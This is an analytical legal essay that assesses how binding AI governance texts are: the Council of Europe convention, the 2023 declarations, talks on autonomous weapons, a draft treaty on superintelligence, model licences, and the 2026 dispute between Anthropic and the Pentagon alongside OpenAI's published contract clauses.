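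Vladislava Stoyanova, a law professor at Lund, traces this compromise through the published drafts in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Stoyanova concludes that the negotiations lowered the level of protection, partly because the treaty regulates private actors only indirectly. The planning committee had said in 2020 that it preferred a framework convention because detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to sign, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

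She also argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weaker, since the convention requires consistency with human rights law, which can supply the missing detail. This is persuasive for members of the Council of Europe, because individuals can bring cases against them at the European Court of Human Rights, which regularly consults other treaties. In 2008 the court ruled against Turkey on collective bargaining, relying partly on articles of the European Social Charter that Turkey had never accepted. The AI convention could influence judgments in the same way, perhaps even before it is in force. The argument is much weaker for signatories such as the United States, Japan and Israel, which are outside that court's jurisdiction.

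### Two declarations from 2023

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is easier to classify. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it at the first global summit on AI safety, in Britain. They "resolve" to work together, "affirm" that developers of the most capable models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and "encourage" those developers to be transparent. None of these verbs creates a duty, and Bolivia failed when it relied on "resolved" in its case against Chile. The declaration also has no final clauses. It is a statement of intent and contains little that a government could be shown to have broken.

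Later conduct also suggests that the Bletchley Declaration is not binding, though less clearly than it might. In the statement from the February 2025 Paris summit, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, the signatories "note the voluntary commitments launched" at Bletchley and Seoul. That may refer mainly to the companies' pledges, and neither Britain nor the United States signed the statement. But it is hard to find a government that has treated Bletchley as law. The Bletchley signatories did fulfil the most definite expectation in the declaration, that they would meet again in 2024.

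The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, has "political" in its title, and the State Department described its guidelines as not legally binding. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, stating that they "believe that the following measures should be implemented", including safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The companies used almost the same wording in the accord of September 2026.

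The declaration recommends steps "such as legal reviews" to keep military AI within international law. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already review new weapons under Article 36, but the United States has not joined. A sentence with "should" in a non-binding text may therefore describe something that one endorser must do under another treaty and its ally need not do. Finding out requires checking the other treaty.

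In the revised version of November 2023, the drafters also dropped the first version's recommendation to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. No endorser had to withdraw, because a declaration of this kind can be rewritten without ratification.

### Autonomous weapons: an instrument of unknown type

For more than a decade, governments have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In November 2026 the parties met in Geneva to decide what to do next.

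In October, Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed that states start negotiations and complete a "draft protocol" by 2028 (Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028* (2026)). A protocol to this convention is a treaty. The parties instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international "instrument", and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework (Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

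The word "instrument" is useful when parties disagree, because it can mean either a treaty or a declaration. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding text. The Swiss hosts called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

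Both reactions are defensible. The criteria can't yet classify the decision, because there are no clauses to grade and the participants have expressly left legal intent open. The decision does oblige the experts to meet and draft, which is more than the earlier discussions had produced, but it doesn't include a promise to agree.

Drafting the clauses before choosing the form has a cost, I think a serious one, though the opposite order has costs too.

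Delegates who do not know whether a sentence will bind them tend to draft as though it will, so the text may be as cautious as a treaty but no more binding than a declaration. Choosing a binding form first can drive away the governments whose weapons matter most. Talks on cluster munitions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons collapsed in 2011 because delegates could not reach consensus. By then a group of governments had concluded a separate treaty banning the weapons. More than 100 states have joined it, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

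Even a binding protocol would apply only to those of the 128 parties that notify their consent to it, and it would take effect only after 20 had done so. If the experts produce a protocol in 2028, the list of consenting states will be as important as the wording of its commitments.

### What a text written to bind looks like

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic on the current path, have drafted a treaty to prevent anyone from building it. No government has signed the treaty, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the political will is missing (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Its drafting still makes a good contrast with that of the Paris Declaration.

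Its thresholds are numbers. The draft measures the computing operations used to train a model, and sorts training runs into three groups.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval, and the authorities monitor it |
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |

The upper limit on computing power for training is a hundredth of the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times the permitted amount. A company could meet the Seoul promise by revising its own view of what is risky, but it could not meet this limit that way. The limit's weakness is that computing power only approximates danger. Algorithms improve each year, so the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model. Scher and colleagues therefore also restrict research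 on algorithms and allow the parties to change the thresholds.

Much of the proposal concerns verification, because the United States and China would lead the coalition and neither would trust the other. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and give inspectors continuing physical access until tamper-resistant monitoring can be built into the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. This limit is reasonably consistent with the proposal's limits on computation. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about two years to reach the prohibited level. They could reach the level that requires approval in about a week, however, so small violations could escape notice.

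A signed version would do well on all but the last of the seven criteria. An Executive Council would run the agreement, and its first members would be the United States and China. Other countries could face sanctions for a breach, but no outside judge would rule on a breach by either of those two. Each would have to rely on its own inspectors and its own power to retaliate. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar problem with permanent members of the Security Council, and it has no inspectors.

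A strict treaty can fail without anyone breaking it if a party withdraws. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Three months would be too short for a ban on large training runs, because a state that already had the chips could prepare during the notice period and start training the day after it ended. A longer notice period would help, as would requiring monitoring to continue until the chips are dispersed. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention generally bars parties from leaving unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, in which case they must give a year's notice.

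### Treaty form and demanding clauses

Whether a document is a treaty does not determine how demanding its clauses are. The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, but a government could comply with its clause on bans just by considering a ban. The Paris shutdown clause is more demanding of developers than anything in the convention, but no one can enforce it as an agreement. The superintelligence draft has the most demanding clauses of all, but it has no parties.

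This is partly a result of bargaining. Kal Raustiala, an American law professor, argued in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) that the features of an agreement trade off against one another, so insisting on a binding form can make the text less demanding. The Council of Europe's planners likewise noted that states would sign a looser convention more readily. This is only a tendency, since the EU AI Act is both binding and fairly demanding, but EU governments can outvote one another and had an existing court to rely on.

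People who favour starting with the form can point to the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained hardly any duty to reduce the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Two years later its parties added the Montreal Protocol, which set dated cuts and worked. The AI convention's preamble also provides for "further instruments" on specific issues. But the ozone negotiators had a few well-defined chemicals to control and manufacturers who could sell substitutes. For AI the first step is still incomplete, and only the EU has taken it among the convention's 21 signatories.

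## Testing the criteria on restrictions on how AI may be used

Companies that supply AI models usually forbid some uses of them, such as designing weapons or tracking individuals. These restrictions are nearly always part of a contract or licence, so the intent to be legally bound is seldom in doubt. How binding they are depends on the wording, who can change it, and whether the supplier would learn of a breach.

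### How a usage policy binds a customer

Suppliers normally list forbidden uses in a separate usage policy. On its own, this policy has no more contractual force than a safety framework. It binds customers when the contract they accept requires them to comply with it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Companies accept the contract by signing it, and consumers usually do so by ticking a box.

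A link that nobody has to click is much weaker. In 2011 Barnes & Noble cancelled Kevin Nguyen's order for two tablets. When he sued, the company relied on an arbitration clause in terms linked at the foot of its web pages. In 2014 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the clause against him because he had neither read the terms nor done anything to show that he accepted them.

Suppliers usually reserve the right to update their usage policies, and new risks give them a reason to. But customers must learn of a change before it binds them. In 2007 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a telephone customer, Joe Douglas, was not bound by terms his provider had posted on its website without telling him. Large customers often negotiate further protection. Federal purchasing rules, for example, can require the government to sign a supplier's revised terms before they take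 away any of its rights.

A supplier that discovers a breach can suspend the account, end the contract or sue. Suspension is by far the most useful when the model runs on the supplier's own computers, because it needs no judge and takes effect at once. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Suing is much less attractive because, as in the city example, the supplier's own loss is usually small.

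### Licences for downloadable models

A supplier cannot suspend a model that customers have downloaded. It can only attach conditions to the download, and some suppliers attach hardly any. For example, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under a standard open-source licence, with a one-paragraph usage policy in which it asks users to obey the law.

Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, dated April 2025, is much stricter. Using the models counts as accepting the licence. The licence requires users to "adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy", which it incorporates by reference. In that policy, users agree not to use Llama 4 for military purposes, espionage or many other activities. Meta can end the licence after any breach, and the user must then delete the model.

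A company that uses Llama 4 to choose targets for a drone without Meta's permission breaks its contract with Meta. Whether it also infringes Meta's copyright depends partly on whether the restriction is a condition of the licence or a separate promise, which lawyers call a covenant. A licence is permission to do what copyright would otherwise forbid. A company that breaks a condition loses that permission and becomes an infringer, whereas one that breaks a covenant keeps it and owes damages for breach of contract.

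In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), Matthew Katzer's company had copied files from Robert Jacobsen's free software for controlling model trains into a commercial product, leaving out the authors' names and copyright notices that the licence required. The trial judge thought these requirements were only promises, but the appeals court disagreed. The licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met them, and under California law those words normally create a condition.

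Two years later, *MDY v. Blizzard* went the other way. Michael Donnelly sold Glider, a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* while its owner was away. The game's terms banned such bots, so its publisher, Blizzard, argued that players who used Glider were infringing copyright and that Donnelly was responsible. The appeals court for the western states held that the ban was a promise. It added that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach involves something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying. Using a bot did not copy or alter the game's code. The judges worried that a software company could otherwise turn any conduct it disliked into infringement. (Blizzard won part of the case under a separate law on bypassing technical protections.)

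Meta's military ban looks like a promise under both decisions. The policy is worded as an agreement not to do certain things, and a company that uses the model to choose military targets copies it in the same way as one that uses it to write advertisements. In the same policy, Meta does not grant companies based in the European Union rights in the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. This exclusion limits the permission itself, so a company that ignored it would be copying without a licence.

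All this assumes that copyright covers model weights, which is doubtful. American copyright protects works created by humans, and an algorithm sets the weights during training. Developers can argue that people chose the data, the design and the training method, but copyright does not protect methods, and it is unclear how much of those choices remains in the weights as expression. Meta claimed copyright in 2023, when it sent takedown notices after the first LLaMA weights leaked, but sending a notice does not establish that the copyright exists.

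Without copyright, a licence can still work as a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced the licence on a CD-ROM of telephone listings, although it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. But the court said that a contract binds only the people who made it, so the licence would not bind somebody who found the disc in the street. The same is probably true of someone who copies model weights from a third party and never accepts the licence. Some licences address this by requiring anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions, which helps only if everyone in the chain does so.

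### The limits the Pentagon rejected

The most important dispute over a use restriction so far is between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The dispute led to two lawsuits, and the Northern District of California's ruling in one of them, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), sets out many of the facts.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, mostly through other companies' platforms. Those companies had agreed to a special usage policy that was looser than the commercial one. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The judge called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technologically or see what the department typed into the model. Like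 the developer in the invented city contract, it had a flat prohibition and no access to the logs.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include such a term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

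Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new contract draft with the words "I think we are very close here."

### Who should decide which uses are allowed?

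The government's main argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that limit them, whereas Amodei is unelected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses".

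Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions, and wrote that it was free to choose other contractors. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law had not caught up with the technology. Officials can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He defended the limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, though he did not rule out such weapons in future.

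The accountability argument is strong against a supplier that wants to approve operations one at a time. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic suggested something close to this in December 2025, when its negotiators said the department would have to call in real time for an exception. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic sought any control beyond the usage policy, but even a supplier's power to grant exceptions during an operation would be a real problem for a commander.

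The argument that a supplier's limit amounts to a veto is weaker when the limit is written in advance. The department can read it, decide that it is unacceptable and buy from someone else, so officials still make the decision. Suppliers also often refuse terms for commercial reasons without anyone calling it a veto. The government can fairly reply that this works only while there are other suppliers. If the few companies with the best models all refused the same use, their contracts would in effect set national policy. The standard of "lawful" use also has a weakness, because the officials who want to use a system are often the ones whose lawyers decide, sometimes in secret, what the law allows.

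### Two courts, two answers

Both lawsuits concerned what the government could do to a supplier that would not remove the two restrictions, not whether the restrictions bound anyone. Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She accepted that the department could choose its vendors, but held that the wider measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The statute in that case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic could not access or alter Claude once the department had installed it, and that the department tested each new version before approving it.

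The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026. The majority held that the second statute, which refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, does not require bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and that these had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He thought the department reasonably feared that the company might change Claude's design to block uses that the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

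The judges disagreed about the same evidence. Katsas gave weight to a dispute over whether the prohibitions covered a military operation then under way. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had raised a question with a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Lin also attributed the best-known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model. Her account seems more complete on both points, but it does not fully answer Katsas's concern, which was partly about how Anthropic might train later models.

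On free speech, Katsas held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," he wrote, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He noted that the department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, even though the company had argued publicly for limits for years.

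Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the statute as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion. She argued that the majority's definition would cover any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies that had backed Anthropic in court, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA has an interest in the outcome, but Henderson's reading fits the verbs around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person".

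On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 20, when the request was apparently still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic reads the department's letter as leaving its other customers unaffected.

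### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", which rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. It also reproduces some of the contract, which is unusual, so readers can compare the red lines with the clauses.

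The first sentence of the extract allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". This permission adds no restriction, since no contract can authorise a crime. It affects the supplier, which would normally break the contract by refusing a lawful use that no other clause excluded.

The weapons clause is narrower than the red line. It bars the department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main American rule on the subject is the department's own Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials could argue that appropriate judgment is less than human control, in which case the clause might rarely apply.

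Besides this wording, OpenAI relies on running the model on cloud servers under its own safety controls. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself. Cloud deployment may keep the model out of a missile, but is less obviously a barrier to a system that sends images to a server and receives a list of targets.

The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the surveillance laws it had just listed. A lawyer for the department could argue that any monitoring those laws permit is constrained and therefore allowed. On March 2 OpenAI published stronger language, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, "including through the procurement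 or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

That addition covers the purchased records that Amodei had described as legal to buy, so it appears to forbid something the law allows. But "intentionally" leaves out surveillance that happens as a by-product of another task. The sentence also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which the department could read as "to the extent the law already requires". OpenAI would reply that this reading makes the words about purchased data pointless, and its argument is stronger because judges try to avoid such readings.

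### What a clause that repeats the law adds

A promise to obey existing law does not require the promisor to behave differently, but it can give a new party the right to complain. People who suspect secret surveillance often cannot sue because they cannot prove they were watched. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected a suit by lawyers and journalists for that reason. A supplier whose contract includes such a promise has to show only that the customer used the system unlawfully, not that the supplier itself was a target.

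The new right usually belongs only to the supplier. In *Astra*, the Supreme Court stopped a county from suing over drug-pricing agreements, partly because those agreements only repeated the manufacturers' duties under a statute. A person whose data the department misused would probably fail for the same reason if they sued on OpenAI's contract.

OpenAI's right to terminate may also be less useful than it sounds. The company says it could terminate "as with any contract" if the government broke the terms. But standard federal contracts require the supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending, and a supplier that sues the government over a contract can normally get money but not an order making the government stop. The Pentagon also buys some technology under agreements outside the standard rules, so the usefulness of OpenAI's right depends largely on which kind of agreement this is.

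### Do these clauses follow changes in the law?

OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so the department would have to meet the current standards even if Congress or the department relaxed them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) addressed this claim within days in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, drawing attention to the words "consistent with applicable law".

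Parties can freeze a standard by requiring compliance with a named rule "as in force on 1 March 2026". That text then remains a contract term after the rule changes. Congress could still legislate, but the government might have to pay damages for breaking its promise. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after Congress abolished an accounting treatment that regulators had promised them.

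When a contract refers to the law in general terms, the reference usually includes later changes to that law. A 2007 contract between the television company DIRECTV and its customers dropped its arbitration requirement if "the law of your state" would not enforce a ban on class claims. California law did not enforce such bans at the time, but in 2011 the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode the California rule. Two customers argued that the contract still referred to the old rule. In *DIRECTV v. Imburgia* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three, finding nothing in the contract to suggest that "the law of your state" included a rule that was no longer valid.

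Most of OpenAI's published language is general in this way. "Applicable law", "Department policy" and "applicable DoD directives" carry no date, and the years in phrases like "National Security Act of 1947" are only parts of the names. But the sentence on testing cites Directive 3000.09 "dtd 25 January 2023", so OpenAI has a good argument that the 2023 version applies there even if the department later changes or replaces it. That date makes the same argument harder for the undated references, because it shows that the drafters knew how to fix a version.

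OpenAI's published explanation is some evidence of what it thought it was agreeing to, but it comes from one side and does not prove that the department agreed. Similarly, the Bahraini foreign minister's account of the Doha minutes did not change what he had signed. OpenAI published only extracts of the contract, so the rest may settle the point. If it does not, the department can probably loosen the weapons clause by rewriting its own policy. The clause on purchased data will then be more durable, because it does not depend on another text.

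The table applies the seven criteria to four restrictions. It treats OpenAI's account of its technical access as correct.

| Criterion | Claude: military bans before 2026 | Llama 4: ban on military use | OpenAI: weapons clause | OpenAI: surveillance clause of March 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal intent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position in the text | Yes: policy incorporated | Yes: policy incorporated | Yes | Yes |
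| Duty-bearer | Partly: platform companies agreed to it | Yes: "you" | Partly: the department is not named | Partly: the department is named only in the explanation |
| Mandatory wording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Definiteness | Partly: its scope came into dispute | Yes | Partly: depends on other rules | Yes |
| Discretion left to the promisor | Yes | Yes | Partly: the department writes the main rule | Partly: "intentionally" |
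| Enforcement route | Partly: no view of use | Partly: no view of use | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Binding but hard to enforce | Binding but hard to enforce | Binding and enforceable | Binding and enforceable |

The criteria give the same result for both OpenAI clauses, although the weapons clause may require almost nothing. Anthropic's bans required more, but the company had no way to check whether anyone followed them.

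OpenAI is better placed to enforce its restrictions because it keeps control of the system, including the right to run and update the software that blocks forbidden uses. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the statute, that kind of control makes a supplier a risk, whatever its motives. OpenAI is safe from that label for now because the department accepted its terms. If they disagreed about what counts as domestic surveillance, the department could cite the controls that make OpenAI's clause enforceable as grounds for excluding the company.
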